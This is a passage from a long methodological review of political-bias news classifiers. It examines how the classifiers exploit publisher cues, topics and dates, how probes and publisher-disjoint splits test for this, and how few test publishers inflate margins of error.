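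To get this result, they first had to remove cues with no political meaning. They dropped any phrase with more than 90% of its uses in a single newspaper, such as "Squawk Box", the name of a CNBC programme. They also converted British spellings to American ones and removed direct quotations. A classifier trained on ordinary articles can use both "riots" and "Squawk Box", since either helps it match its training labels.

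### Two tests of existing classifiers

Chun and colleagues then tested whether classifiers trained only on political leaning pick up such cues. They trained six models on a random split of the articles. HLSTM and HAN build an article's vector from its words and sentences. GNN and TE start from sentence vectors produced by RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The other two models are BERT and RoBERTa, which process only the first 512 tokens of an article.

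Their first test was a probe. They replaced each trained model's final layer with a new one and trained it to name the publisher, keeping the rest of the model frozen. If the new layer can do this, the model's internal representation of an article must contain information about who published it.

In the second test, they inserted a cue from one publisher at the top of an article with a different leaning, then checked whether the prediction changed. For example, adding "View all New York Times letters" to a right-leaning article should not make the classifier label it left-wing. They used cues from nine publishers, three for each leaning, and tried each cue on 500 articles.

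The flip rates in the table are plain averages of the rates that Chun and colleagues report separately for the nine publishers.

| Model | Accuracy on leaning | Accuracy on publisher (probe) | Flip rate, whole-sentence and template cues | Flip rate, partial cues | Flip rate, all cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLSTM | 78% | 54% | 36% | 52% | 44% |
| HAN | 83% | 60% | 27% | 43% | 35% |
| GNN | 82% | 55% | 50% | 56% | 53% |
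| TE | 78% | 64% | 27% | 30% | 29% |
| BERT | 83% | 73% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| RoBERTa | 87% | 78% | 50% | 65% | 58% |

Chun and colleagues conclude that the models rely on publisher cues to predict an article's political leaning. The insertions support this conclusion much better than the probe does.

### What can a probe show?

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that training on political leaning put it there or that the model uses it.

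To tell whether a model picked up traces of the publisher during training on political labels, one needs to run the same probe on it before that training. Chun and colleagues report no such control, and it could make a big difference for four of the six models. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned from huge amounts of text before they saw a political label. GNN and TE use sentence vectors from a frozen copy of RoBERTa, so any trace of the publisher in those vectors was there from the start.

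Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* how misleading a probe can be without such a control. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did about the same on models trained on sentences in mixed tenses.

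Much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random word vectors instead, one model's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. Even an untrained network can do well on a probe. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that a probe predicting how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on the same network with random settings. The input description of the molecule already contained nearly all the information.

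The same could be true of news. An article's text contains "Mr." and double dashes, and almost any reasonable way of turning the text into numbers will preserve some trace of them. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) also says that probe results should be compared with results from random features.

A probe can also be so flexible that it learns the task by itself. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes also training the probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real labels means little. This is less of a worry for Chun and colleagues because their probe is a single linear layer, and Belinkov notes that linear probes usually do much worse on random labels than on real ones.

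Even with every control in place, a model may contain information that it does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with small models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could recover both how deeply nested a bracket was and which bracket had to close next. Removing the depth information barely affected the models' performance, but blocking the path to the bracket that had to close next ruined it.

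A low probe score for the publisher would not prove that a classifier ignores it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of models that count objects in images, found that altering some parts of a model changed its answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count from those parts.

Among the news classifiers, too, a higher probe score doesn't always come with a higher flip rate. TE and GNN both start from RoBERTa's sentence vectors. The probe identified the publisher more accurately from TE than from GNN (64% against 55%), but the inserted cues flipped far fewer of TE's predictions (29% against 53%). RoBERTa also has a higher probe score than BERT and a lower flip rate. If a probe score measured how heavily a model relies on the publisher, we would expect the model with the higher score to have the higher flip rate in both comparisons.

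### How much do the flip rates exaggerate?

Inserting a cue into an article and measuring how the classifier's answer changes tests directly whether the classifier uses that cue. For the flip rates in the table, Chun and colleagues averaged only the most effective half of the whole-sentence and template cues, and only the top 5% of the partial cues, so the rates are higher than they would be for a typical cue.

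For RoBERTa and *Politico*, the top 14 of 280 partial cues flipped 82% of predictions on average. The other 266 might have flipped almost as many or none, so the average for all 280 could be anywhere from 4% to 82%. The top 33 of the 66 whole-sentence and template cues averaged 83%, so the average for all 66 would be about 41% even if the other 33 never flipped a prediction.

Applying the same reasoning to all nine publishers gives a minimum effect of roughly 25% for RoBERTa's whole-sentence and template cues, and 13% for HAN and TE. These are still large effects for sentences that mostly invite readers to sign up for a newsletter. For the partial cues, the minimum is about 4% even for BERT, the most easily affected model, so the headline figures are very weak evidence about an ordinary stylistic habit.

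Another problem with the partial cues is that an expression taken from a *Townhall* article may bring political words with it, and a classifier that relies on political content should respond to them. Partial cues from the three centre publishers had an average flip rate of 78%, compared with 47% for the left and 36% for the right. Perhaps a dry sentence at the top makes an article look more neutral, in which case the classifier's response would be partly reasonable. The newsletter notices are cleaner evidence because they contain no politics.

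The test also lacks a neutral comparison, such as adding a sentence about the weather. That would probably change some predictions too, particularly for articles that are hard to classify. The test puts the cue in a prominent position at the top of the article, but many newsletter notices normally appear further down. BERT and RoBERTa cut off the end of long articles, so in practice their input might not include such a notice. The reported rates also don't separate flips towards the leaning of the cue's publisher from other flips.

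One result suggests that the models learned these cues as signs of particular publishers. Whole-sentence and template cues from *The Hill* flipped 6% to 18% of predictions, depending on the model, while those from *Politico* flipped 41% to 83%. Chun and colleagues point out that one of the *Politico* cues appears in about 250 articles and one from *The Hill* in about 50. If any odd sentence at the top of an article could confuse the models, how often they had seen it in training should not matter so much.

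In other ways, the test may understate how much the models depend on the publisher. A Fox News article keeps its own dashes, notices and habits of phrasing after someone adds a line from *Politico*. A classifier could ignore the new line because all the other cues point to Fox, and it would then appear to be classifying by politics. Deleting the article's own cues would help settle this, but only if researchers could find them all.

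The opposite edit keeps the publisher's style and changes the content. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on detecting misinformation, tried this on a fake-news classifier whose training examples of real news all came from Reuters. The researchers took 100 articles each from Reuters and the *New York Times*, and in half of them they changed names, negated verbs and altered statistics. The classifier did no better than chance at telling the altered articles from the originals. House style probably doesn't fully explain this result, because nobody can spot a changed statistic without knowing the right one. A fairer test would be to rewrite a conservative political article to argue the liberal side, leave the newsletter notice in place, and see whether the prediction changes.

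## What happens when the classifier meets publishers it has never seen?

Researchers can't delete every publisher cue from an article, because nobody knows what all the cues are. They can instead use a publisher-disjoint split, which puts all of a publisher's articles in either the training set or the test set. Cues that identify a training publisher should then be of little use in the test. A classifier that judges politics from the text should do almost as well on new publishers as on familiar ones, whereas one that works by recognising publishers should do much worse.

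New publishers are also where a classifier would be most useful. If AllSides has already rated a publisher, anyone can look up the rating, so a classifier that works only on rated publishers may add little.

### Two training sets, one test set

Baly and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time, on familiar and on new publishers. They used the same test articles both times:

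1. They took 100 articles from each of 12 publishers, which gave a test set of 1,200.
2. They set aside the other 5,470 articles from those 12 publishers.
3. For the publisher-disjoint split, they divided the remaining 61 publishers into 46 for training (22,969 articles) and 15 for validation (5,098 articles).
4. For the random split, they put the 5,470 articles back and divided the whole pool at random into 26,828 training articles and 6,709 validation articles.

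In the random split, about four-fifths of the returned articles go into the training set, so the classifier trains on roughly 365 other articles from the average test publisher. In the publisher-disjoint split, it trains on no articles from the test publishers.

| Classifier | Split | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Random | 66.17% | 65.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Publisher-disjoint | 32.30% | 31.51 | 0.97 |
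| BERT | Random | 79.83% | 80.19 | 0.33 |
| BERT | Publisher-disjoint | 36.75% | 35.53 | 0.90 |
| Always the commonest label | (same test set) | 41.67% | 19.61 | 0.92 |

On new publishers, both networks were right less often than a program that gives every article the same label, but that program benefits from uneven class sizes. Its three scores fit a test set with 500 articles from one side, 400 from the other and 300 from the centre. On such a set, picking labels at random would give an accuracy of 33%, a macro-F1 of about 33 and a mean absolute error of 0.92. BERT did slightly better than random picking and the LSTM slightly worse.

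Both conditions use the same test articles, so harder articles cannot explain the fall. The publisher-disjoint training set is 14% smaller, but this probably matters little. When Hong and colleagues cut BERT's training set from 21,900 articles to 10,000, its macro-F1 on new publishers dropped by less than a point. BERT lost 43 points in Baly and colleagues' experiment, and most of that loss must come from having no articles from the test publishers in the training set.

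### Do other studies find the same fall?

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, using classifiers that separate reliable from unreliable news. They labelled articles by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of their publishers and balanced the classes so that guessing would score 50%. To test on unseen publishers, they averaged results over five splits with no publisher in both the training and test data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 96.94% to 80.36% on unseen publishers when it was given an article's title and text. With titles alone, it fell from 85.22% to 70.40%, and the accuracy of a simple classifier that adds up word weights fell from 77.45% to 67.18%.

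They also tested how well a classifier could score just by memorising publishers. They shuffled the labels among the publishers, so that "unreliable" had no connection to a publisher's reliability. A classifier could then predict a test article's label only by working out who published it. On a random split, RoBERTa still scored 95.04%, less than two points below its result with the real labels.

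So publisher recognition could account for nearly all of the 96.94%. This is better evidence than comparing two versions of BERT trained for different tasks, because the network, the articles and the form of the task stay the same. RoBERTa may still have used the content when the labels meant something. It scored 80.36% on new publishers, well above guessing, so it had probably learned something that carried over to them. The same test would be easy to run on the AllSides dataset by shuffling the leanings among its publishers.

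For political leaning, Kamal and colleagues found that BERT fell from 74.9% to 51.6% with a different set of test publishers. More recently, in 2026, Chatterjee and Bauer trained RoBERTa five times on their own publisher-disjoint version of the AllSides dataset. Its macro-F1 averaged 34.4, or 34.9 in a second set of results. Random guessing among the three labels scores about 33 at best.

Chatterjee and Bauer also gave RoBERTa extra training on other news articles before training it on the AllSides labels. With about 339,000 extra articles, different versions scored between 31.3 and 37.3. With the full collection of about a million, the best version scored 38.6. These scores may be slightly too high because the researchers used the test labels to choose the length of the extra training and the number of comparisons between articles, which is why they call their AllSides findings exploratory.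 The plain RoBERTa score should be less affected, since that model had no extra training to adjust.

Six years after Baly and colleagues' paper, a similar classifier still scored close to chance on new publishers. But RoBERTa dates from 2019, so this result is not evidence about the large language models of 2026.

Some kinds of news classifier can avoid low scores on new publishers. The French topic classifier in *FrenchNews-7* had a macro-F1 of 79.8 on 2,100 articles from four new publishers. People who could not see the publisher or the web address chose the publisher's own category for 82.6% of a sample of 270 articles. Agreement was only 55% in the economy category, probably because publishers use their own discretion when filing stories that mix politics and economics. For the other categories, readers can mostly tell from the text where an article belongs, so a classifier can learn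 to do so without recognising the publisher.

### What else could lower the score?

The AllSides dataset has no comparable check with human readers. If AllSides copied the article labels from its publisher ratings, a classifier that judged every article's politics correctly would still be marked wrong on every unslanted news report from a partisan publisher. Braghieri and colleagues' scores suggest that, on a random sample of articles from Fox News and the *New York Times*, such a classifier would match the publisher's label at most half the time.

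AllSides probably picks more typical articles than that, so the highest score possible for a classifier that judged articles by their content is probably above 50%. To estimate that score, researchers would need people to label a sample of the test articles without seeing who published them. Until then, it's hard to say how much of the gap between 36.75% and 100% is due to the classifier. The fall from 79.83% to 36.75% is easier to interpret, because the labels were the same in both conditions.

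Holding out publishers for testing may also deprive the classifier of legitimate political knowledge. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine that favours free markets but is liberal on drugs and immigration. If it is the only libertarian publisher in the dataset and all its articles are in the test set, the classifier cannot learn that combination of views during training. It might then mislabel *Reason* even if it did not rely on house style.

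Most studies also use different test articles for the two conditions, which introduces other differences, such as the balance of real and fake articles. When Verma tested a simple fake-news classifier on articles from different sections of the news, its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. But the new test set had a larger share of real articles, so there were more chances for false alarms per fake article. After Verma randomly discarded real articles to match the original balance, F1 was 0.94, which means that class balance accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent fall.

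A new set of publishers can easily change the balance between left and right. Left-wing articles outnumber right-wing ones by nearly three to one in Chatterjee and Bauer's test set, as calculated from the error rates they report, although they had curated the dataset to balance the labels. The topics can change too, and so can the difficulty, because opinion columns are easier to classify than reports from Congress.

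Baly and colleagues avoid these problems in testing by using the same test set twice, but their validation sets still differ. Hong and colleagues count 1,640 left, 618 centre and only 98 right articles in the released files for the publisher-disjoint validation set. Researchers often keep the version of a classifier with the best macro-F1 on the validation set. Here a third of that score would depend on the 98 right-leaning articles, so they could easily keep the wrong version.

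### Is a new publisher really new?

The opposite error can occur when a classifier scores well on a publisher that is new in name only. If "CNN" went into the training set and "CNN (Web News)" into the test set, a classifier could use CNN's house style to label articles from a supposedly new publisher. Hong and colleagues prevented this by merging such entries. Such leaks raise the score on new publishers, making the fall in performance look smaller than it is.

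Merging does not remove text that publishers share. Hong and colleagues' training set includes the Associated Press and Reuters, whose reports other publishers reprint, and one of their test sets includes ABC News. An ABC article could therefore match a training article almost word for word. Researchers can find such pairs by searching for duplicates across the split. In the ISOT fake-news dataset, Verma found that 19.4% of the test articles in an uncleaned random split also appeared word for word in the training set.

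A new publisher can also resemble one in the training set without sharing its owner or its text. For example, a new conservative website might have similar punctuation, headlines and newsletter notices to several conservative websites in the training set. The classifier could then label it correctly from style alone, so a high score on new publishers would not prove that the classifier relies on political content.

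Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect. For each test publisher, they measured the distance to the most similar training publisher with the opposite label, and divided it by the distance to the most similar one with the same label. A high ratio means the publisher's closest match has the same label. On their simplest distance measure, the ratio averaged 11.59 for the ten publishers that RoBERTa classified best and 5.79 for the ten it classified worst. Three other measures gave the same pattern.

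This is weaker evidence for the idea than it seems, because the distances come from RoBERTa's own representation of the articles. The classifier's last layer uses that representation to choose the label, so correctly classified articles will tend to lie near training articles with the same label, whatever the reason. A better test would use a measure computed separately, for example from punctuation or web-page templates.

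### How much can 12 publishers tell us?

The 1,200 articles in the test set come from only 12 publishers, so they provide less evidence than 1,200 independent articles would. If a classifier mistakes one *Politico* article for a left-wing one, it will probably make the same mistake on many others, so the hundredth *Politico* article adds very little information beyond the first few.

Statisticians describe this with the within-publisher correlation, *ρ*. It measures how much more alike the classifier's results are for two articles from the same publisher than for two articles from different ones. At 0, knowing the publisher does not help to predict whether the classifier will be right. At 1, the classifier gets all of a publisher's articles right or all of them wrong. With *N* articles in total and *m* from each publisher, the test set carries about as much information as

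*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent articles. If we assume a correlation of 0.3, Baly and colleagues' test set is worth

1,200 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 1,200 / 30.7 ≈ 39

independent articles. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 39) ≈ 0.16, or about 16 points either way. Other correlations give:

| Within-publisher correlation | Equivalent independent articles | Margin of error |
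|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | ±3 points |
| 0.1 | 110 | ±9 points |
| 0.3 | 39 | ±16 points |
| 0.5 | 24 | ±20 points |
| 1 | 12 | ±28 points |

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but the correlation is unlikely to be near zero. Zhou and colleagues labelled each new publisher by majority vote over RoBERTa's answers for its articles. RoBERTa was right about 80% of single articles, so if its errors were independent, a vote over 100 articles would almost never be wrong. Yet the vote gave the right label for only 85% of publishers and failed even for some with more than 1,000 articles, so the errors must have clustered by publisher.

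BERT's 36.75% has a margin of 16 points, so its score on other publishers of the same kind could be anywhere from about 21% to 52%. We can't conclude that BERT is generally worse than always giving the most common label, and even the 51.41% that Baly and colleagues reached with their best text-only remedy is within that range. We can be much more confident that BERT scores lower on publishers it has never seen. The difference between its two scores is 43 points, and the margin on that difference would be about 20 points even if the scores came from separate groups of 12 publishers.

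These margins also assume that the researchers drew the publishers at random. Baly and colleagues say they sampled the test articles from 12 publishers but don't explain how they chose the publishers, and Kamal and colleagues describe the 12 as hand-picked.

Hong and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test publishers can matter. They made two test sets, each with four left, four centre and four right publishers, none of them seen in training. They trained BERT 20 times on the same data, and its average macro-F1 was 41.7 on one test set and 51.3 on the other. Scores varied by only one or two points between training runs, so almost all of the ten-point gap comes from the publishers. With a correlation of 0.3, a gap this large between two such test sets would be ordinary.

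Results varied even more across Zhou and colleagues' five splits. RoBERTa's accuracy on new publishers ranged from below 60% to above 90%, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points, so a team that ran only one split could have published either result.

Repeating the training and testing on the same publishers does not show how much the scores depend on which publishers were chosen. Baly and colleagues trained each model once. Chatterjee and Bauer trained each of theirs five times and report how much the scores varied, but they used the same test publishers every time, so the variation reflects only chance differences in training.

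Collecting more articles from the same publishers does not help much either. Even with 1,000 articles from each of the 12, the test set would be only as informative as about 40 independent articles. Ten articles from each of 120 publishers would still total 1,200, but they would be as informative as about 324 independent articles, with a margin of error of 5 points.

With a fixed number of publishers, researchers can get a better estimate by repeating the split. They could divide the AllSides publishers into six groups of about 12, keeping sister sites together, and hold out each group in turn, so that every publisher is tested as unseen once. To estimate the margin of error, they could follow *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which resamples whole web domains instead of single documents. They would draw publishers at random with replacement, recompute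 the score, and repeat this many times to see how much the score varies.

Researchers should also report a score for each publisher. An average of 50% could mean the classifier gets about half of each publisher's articles right, or that it gets every article right for six of twelve publishers and every article wrong for the other six. In the second case, the classifier is almost certainly still labelling publishers rather than judging each article, and has guessed the leaning of half of them correctly.

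## How do topics, dates and types of text mislead the classifier?

Testing a classifier on publishers that weren't in its training set prevents it from scoring well by recognising the publisher, but it can still rely on the topic. If right-wing publishers in the training set write more about immigration than left-wing ones do, new right-wing publishers probably do too. A classifier that has only learned to associate immigration with the right will then score well on publishers it has never seen.

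Suppose a training set has 100 stories on immigration, 80 of them from the right, and 100 on climate, 80 of them from the left. A classifier that uses only the topic would label every immigration story "right" and every climate story "left".

| Test set | Immigration, right | Immigration, left | Climate, right | Climate, left | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
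| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mix reversed | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Each of the three sets has 100 left and 100 right stories, so checking the overall balance would not reveal the problem. A random split would not reveal it either, because it gives the test set the same mix as the training set.

Every topic in the AllSides dataset has articles from all three leanings, so topic probably explains little of the 79.83% score that Baly and colleagues report for BERT on publishers included in its training data.

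### Should the topic count as evidence?

Not everyone would call it a mistake for a classifier to use the topic as a sign of bias. Publishers influence which issues people consider important, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. Chatterjee and Bauer note that research on media bias separates the selection of stories from what a publisher says about them. A publisher that reports every crime by an immigrant and ignores every flood is slanted, even if each report is neutral. On this view, a classifier that ignores the topic misses part of the bias.

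The opposing view is that an article's label should describe the article itself. An accurate report on visa numbers isn't right-wing just because the right covers visas more often. A classifier that relies on topic would also label left-wing articles on immigration "right", so a reader looking for the left's view of immigration would not find it.

The two views fit different tasks. In the example above, the topic of one story correctly identifies which side published it 80% of the time. With nine stories drawn at random from one publisher, the more common topic identifies the side correctly 98% of the time. Topic can therefore be good evidence about a publisher, but it doesn't indicate how a particular article treats immigration, however many stories are drawn.

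*Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers* (2024) quotes a study by Ceren Budak and colleagues, who found that major American news organisations present topics in a largely nonpartisan way, except for political scandals. If the wording is mostly neutral, much of a publisher's slant may lie in its choice of stories, and topics could help a classifier identify that slant. But most of the individual articles would still be neutral, so a classifier that used their topics to label them left or right would usually be wrong.

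### How to test for a topic shortcut

The simplest check is a topic-only baseline. Researchers train a program using only each article's topic and test it on the same articles as the full classifier. If the program labels 75% of the articles correctly and the classifier 80%, topic could account for nearly all of the classifier's success. As with publisher recognition, this wouldn't show that the classifier actually uses the shortcut.

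The mix of topics also affects how hard a test is. When Zhou and colleagues tested RoBERTa on unreliable news from new publishers, many of the title words most associated with correct answers were about sport, while the words associated with errors came mostly from political news. A test set with a lot of sports news could therefore make such a classifier look better on politics than it is.

A second check is to hold out whole topics. Chatterjee and Bauer did this with MITweet, a collection of tweets labelled left, centre or right on twelve political issues. On a random split, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 50.7. When they divided the issues into four groups and held out each in turn, its average macro-F1 fell to 27.5, which is worse than random guessing. The reversal rate, the share of left and right tweets that RoBERTa assigned to the opposite side, rose from 33.1% to 62.3%, compared with 50%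 for a coin toss between left and right.

One possible reason is that the same words can mark opposite sides on different issues. "The government should stay out of it" is usually a right-wing opinion about healthcare and a left-wing one about abortion. But the reversal rate had a standard deviation of 16 points across training runs, and there were only four groups of issues, so RoBERTa may not really be worse than chance.

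Chatterjee and Bauer found a similar fall in a related task, judging whether a tweet supports or opposes a named target. RoBERTa scored 70.8 on targets it had trained on and 19.9 on Donald Trump, a target it had not trained on. Extra training on news articles raised the Trump score to 34.5.

As with new publishers, a low score on a new topic doesn't prove that the classifier took a shortcut. Someone who had learned about American politics only from articles on tax could not know which side favours abortion rights.

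The third check compares articles about the same event. A program that used only topic could do no better than chance at telling a left-wing report on a court ruling from a right-wing report on the same ruling, so a classifier that does better must be using something else. It could still be using the publisher's style, so the reports should come from publishers that were not in its training data. The check also excludes events that only one side covered, so it misses much of the evidence of agenda-setting.

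*Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* reports a related experiment on the 300 articles from *In Plain Sight*, three about each event. Classifiers had to separate biased articles, left or right, from neutral ones. When the training set could include other articles about the test events, the best standard classifier was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for always answering "biased". When the test events were entirely new, the best score was 53%, compared with 52% for always answering "biased".

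The paper concludes that the classifiers learn almost nothing without information about the event. But each test set had only 60 articles, so the ten-point advantage amounts to six articles, and the 55% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points.

The same researchers did better by having one program flag biased sentences and another classify the article by how many it contained. This method was right 67% of the time on new events and 60% when events overlapped, both 15 points above always answering "biased". The count does not depend on the names and places in a particular story, but it cannot show whether an article leans left or right.

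A classifier that couldn't rely on topic might still use an article's tone towards the people and issues it covers. Chatterjee (2026) examined this possibility in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, using a language model to score the tone of 9,830 AllSides articles. Chatterjee then estimated how far the label, on a scale from 0 (left) to 2 (right), moves when the tone towards one topic becomes more positive by one standard deviation, controlling for which topics appear in the article.

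A more positive tone towards Trump moved the AllSides label 0.043 to the right. A more positive tone towards the Republican Party also moved it right, while one towards the Democratic Party, Barack Obama or Hillary Clinton moved it left. The three most common topics (elections, politics and presidential elections) had no significant effect.

These directions make sense, but 0.043 is less than a twentieth of the distance from left to centre, so a classifier could not predict an article's label well from its tone towards Trump alone. Chatterjee also did not control for the publisher. If AllSides copied its labels from publisher ratings, the result describes how left-wing and right-wing publishers write, not how a reader judges an article.

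### Can one subtract the topic?

In *DocNet*, Zhu, Cukier and Cruickshank (2024) tried to remove the topic mathematically. Their system links words that tend to occur together in an article's sentences, then turns the resulting network into a vector. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, predicts the article's leaning from that vector. They used 5,490 articles on the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, 1,965 on the Oath Keepers militia and 1,367 on the military's vaccine mandate, each labelled with its publisher's leaning.

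The subtraction was an option for classifying whole publishers, not the core of the system. If *xᵢ* is the vector of article *i*, and there are *n* articles on its topic, the topic's average is

*T* = (1/*n*) Σ *xᵢ*

and the adjusted vector is *xᵢ* − *T*. It represents how the article differs from a typical article on the same topic. Averaging a publisher's adjusted vectors gives one vector for the publisher.

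The subtraction did not help. Averaged over many models, the macro-F1 was 0.483 with it and 0.490 without it. A second version squared the differences, added them up and took the square root, and scored only 0.397. Squaring removes the minus signs, so two publishers that differ from the average in opposite directions can look the same. The sum also grows with the number of articles, which is unrelated to politics.

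The comparison is a weak test of the idea because the averaged results appear to include models trained on a single topic. For those models, subtracting the topic's average shifts every publisher by the same amount, which logistic regression can adjust for. Only the models trained on all three topics together could have benefited. Zhu and colleagues say more research is needed to tell whether the topic is unimportant for classifying publishers or whether there is a better way to extract it.

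Subtraction can also remove some of the politics. Suppose that one number in the vector measures slant, with −1 for left and +1 for right. In the training set described earlier, the average for immigration is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6

Subtracting the topic's average gives a right-wing immigration story a score of +0.4 and a left-wing one −1.6. The average for climate is −0.6, so a right-wing climate story scores +1.6. It looks four times as right-wing as the immigration story, although both started at +1. If only right-wing publishers cover a topic, its average is +1 and every story on it scores 0, or neutral.

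A publisher's choice of topics is also lost. This is strange when rating publishers, because that is where the case for treating agenda-setting as evidence of bias is strongest.

### What happens as the news changes?

Dates, like topics, can create a shortcut for the classifier. Yan, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, collected articles from Salon, a left-wing website, and Townhall, a right-wing one. For 2005 they had 1,613 articles from Salon and 27 from Townhall. For 2014 they had 123 from Salon and 674 from Townhall. A classifier trained on all the years together could learn to treat Hurricane Katrina as a left-wing subject and the Ebola outbreak as a right-wing one, just because of when they happened. Yan and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by training and testing within the same year.

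A classifier also gets out of date. To measure this, researchers trained on two consecutive years of Salon and Townhall articles and tested on each of the next five years. They scored the results by AUC, the chance that a classifier correctly orders a random pair of articles, one from each side. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was about 0.92 within a single year and 0.89 in the first year after training, and it fell further as the gap widened. The two publishers stayed the same throughout, so a classifier loses accuracy over time even on publishers it was trained on.

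Chatterjee points out that a classifier which has learned to treat praise for a subject as a sign of one side will make mistakes once the parties stop disagreeing about that subject.

*Yesterday's News* introduces a benchmark that tests misinformation detectors on such changes separately. It uses distant supervision to get enough labelled articles to hold out one kind at a time, so researchers can test a detector on a new period, event, topic or publisher, or on publishers with a different political leaning. The paper concludes that current detectors cannot generalise to news unlike their training data.

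Most of this design would work for political news classifiers. It would show, for instance, whether a classifier that fails on next year's articles is failing because of new events or new publishers. The test across political leanings would not work. Researchers can train a misinformation detector on left-wing publishers and test it on right-wing ones, but a classifier of political leaning can't learn to tell left from right if it is trained only on left-wing articles.

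The size of the losses doesn't carry over either, because new false stories replace old ones within weeks, while the parties' positions on tax change over years.

### From parliament to the newspaper

Political speeches are tempting training data because everyone knows the speaker's party, so nobody has to rate anything. Speakers also choose their words to suit their side. In the debate over Social Security, Democrats typically spoke of "private accounts" and Republicans of "personal accounts". The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used such phrases to measure the slant of whole newspapers. Yan and colleagues tested whether the same idea works for single articles. These are their results for logistic regression on two-word phrases:

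| Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Congress | 0.83 |
| Salon and Townhall | Salon and Townhall | 0.92 |
| Congress | Salon and Townhall | 0.67 |
| Salon and Townhall | Congress | 0.59 |
| Breitbart and *New York Magazine* | Salon and Townhall | 0.71 |
| Congress | Conservapedia and RationalWiki | 0.49 |

When a classifier was trained on Congress and tested on Salon and Townhall, a technique for finding features common to both kinds of text raised the score only from 0.67 to 0.69. A classifier trained on Congress did no better than guessing on the last pair in the table, a conservative and a liberal online encyclopedia.

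Yan and colleagues conclude that being a Democrat in Congress and writing for a left-wing website are different concepts. That may be true, but their figures suggest that publisher recognition explains much of the fall. A classifier trained on two other news publishers scored 0.71 on Salon and Townhall, hardly better than one trained on Congress. The 0.92 is much higher than both, but in that experiment each side had a single publisher, so a classifier could score well by telling Salon's style from Townhall's, even though the researchers had removed text that obviously identified either.

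Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They added speeches from Congress, which contain information about politics but none about Salon's house style, to a training set of Salon and Townhall articles. The speeches never improved the results, and they made them worse once the training set included at least 10% of the articles.

Classifiers trained on texts from Congress and tested on the media did better than those trained on the media and tested on Congress. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to phrases moving from Congress to the media. New three-word phrases that appeared in both reached Congress a median of six days before they reached the two websites. But the data for 2010 include about 19,000 texts from Congress and 1,800 from the websites, so a new phrase had many more chances to appear in Congress first.

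Yan and colleagues had a program sort the texts into 40 topics and trained a separate classifier for each. The classifiers that worked well within Congress, such as those for health insurance and climate change, also tended to transfer best to the media, so researchers can identify those topics before they have any labelled news. The paper lists abortion among the hard subjects, although one of its five easiest topics includes the phrases "pro-life" and "Planned Parenthood".

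The length of a text can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. In *Automating Political Bias Prediction*, Biessmann (2016) trained classifiers to identify a speaker's party from speeches in the Bundestag, the German parliament. For the parliaments elected in 2009 and 2013, the F1 scores were 0.62 and 0.65 on speeches not used in training, but 0.30 and 0.32 on shorter statements from party manifestos.

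Half of those statements had 12 words or fewer. When Biessmann joined each party's statements on a topic into one longer text, the scores rose to 0.86 and 0.55, though on only 36 and 32 texts. For the first parliament, the shortness of the statements seems to have lowered the score more than the change from speeches to manifestos did. Biessmann also built a website that sorts German news articles by predicted political views, but did not measure its accuracy, so the paper provides no evidence of how well the classifier works on news.

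In the second parliament, the classifier wrongly assigned all eight Green manifesto texts to the two governing groups, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats. Biessmann suggests that the government had adopted Green policies, such as support for renewable energy. If so, what a classifier has learned about one party can become outdated when another party changes its policies.

Tone may also be part of the explanation. Governing parties used more positive words in their speeches. When the Social Democrats moved from opposition into government in 2013, their average tone changed from negative to positive. A manifesto is full of promises, so it may sound more like a governing party's speech than an opposition party's. Biessmann also cites Graeme Hirst and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on parliamentary speeches relied on the language of attack and defence rather than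 ideological vocabulary.

Words like that are weak evidence of a newspaper's politics, because a conservative newspaper attacks a left-wing government and defends a right-wing one without changing its views. Other words that help classify speeches in a legislature, such as "yield back" and "urge my colleagues", are procedural and rarely appear in news. Reporters also quote both sides, so one article on Social Security may contain both "private accounts" and "personal accounts".

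Party language is also a poor measure of how far left or right someone is. Yan and colleagues used speeches to estimate the ideology of each member of the House of Representatives. The estimates separated the two parties well, but within each party they correlated only weakly with how members voted. Words that separate Democrats from Republicans may therefore not be enough for a news classifier, which also has to identify publishers and articles in the centre.

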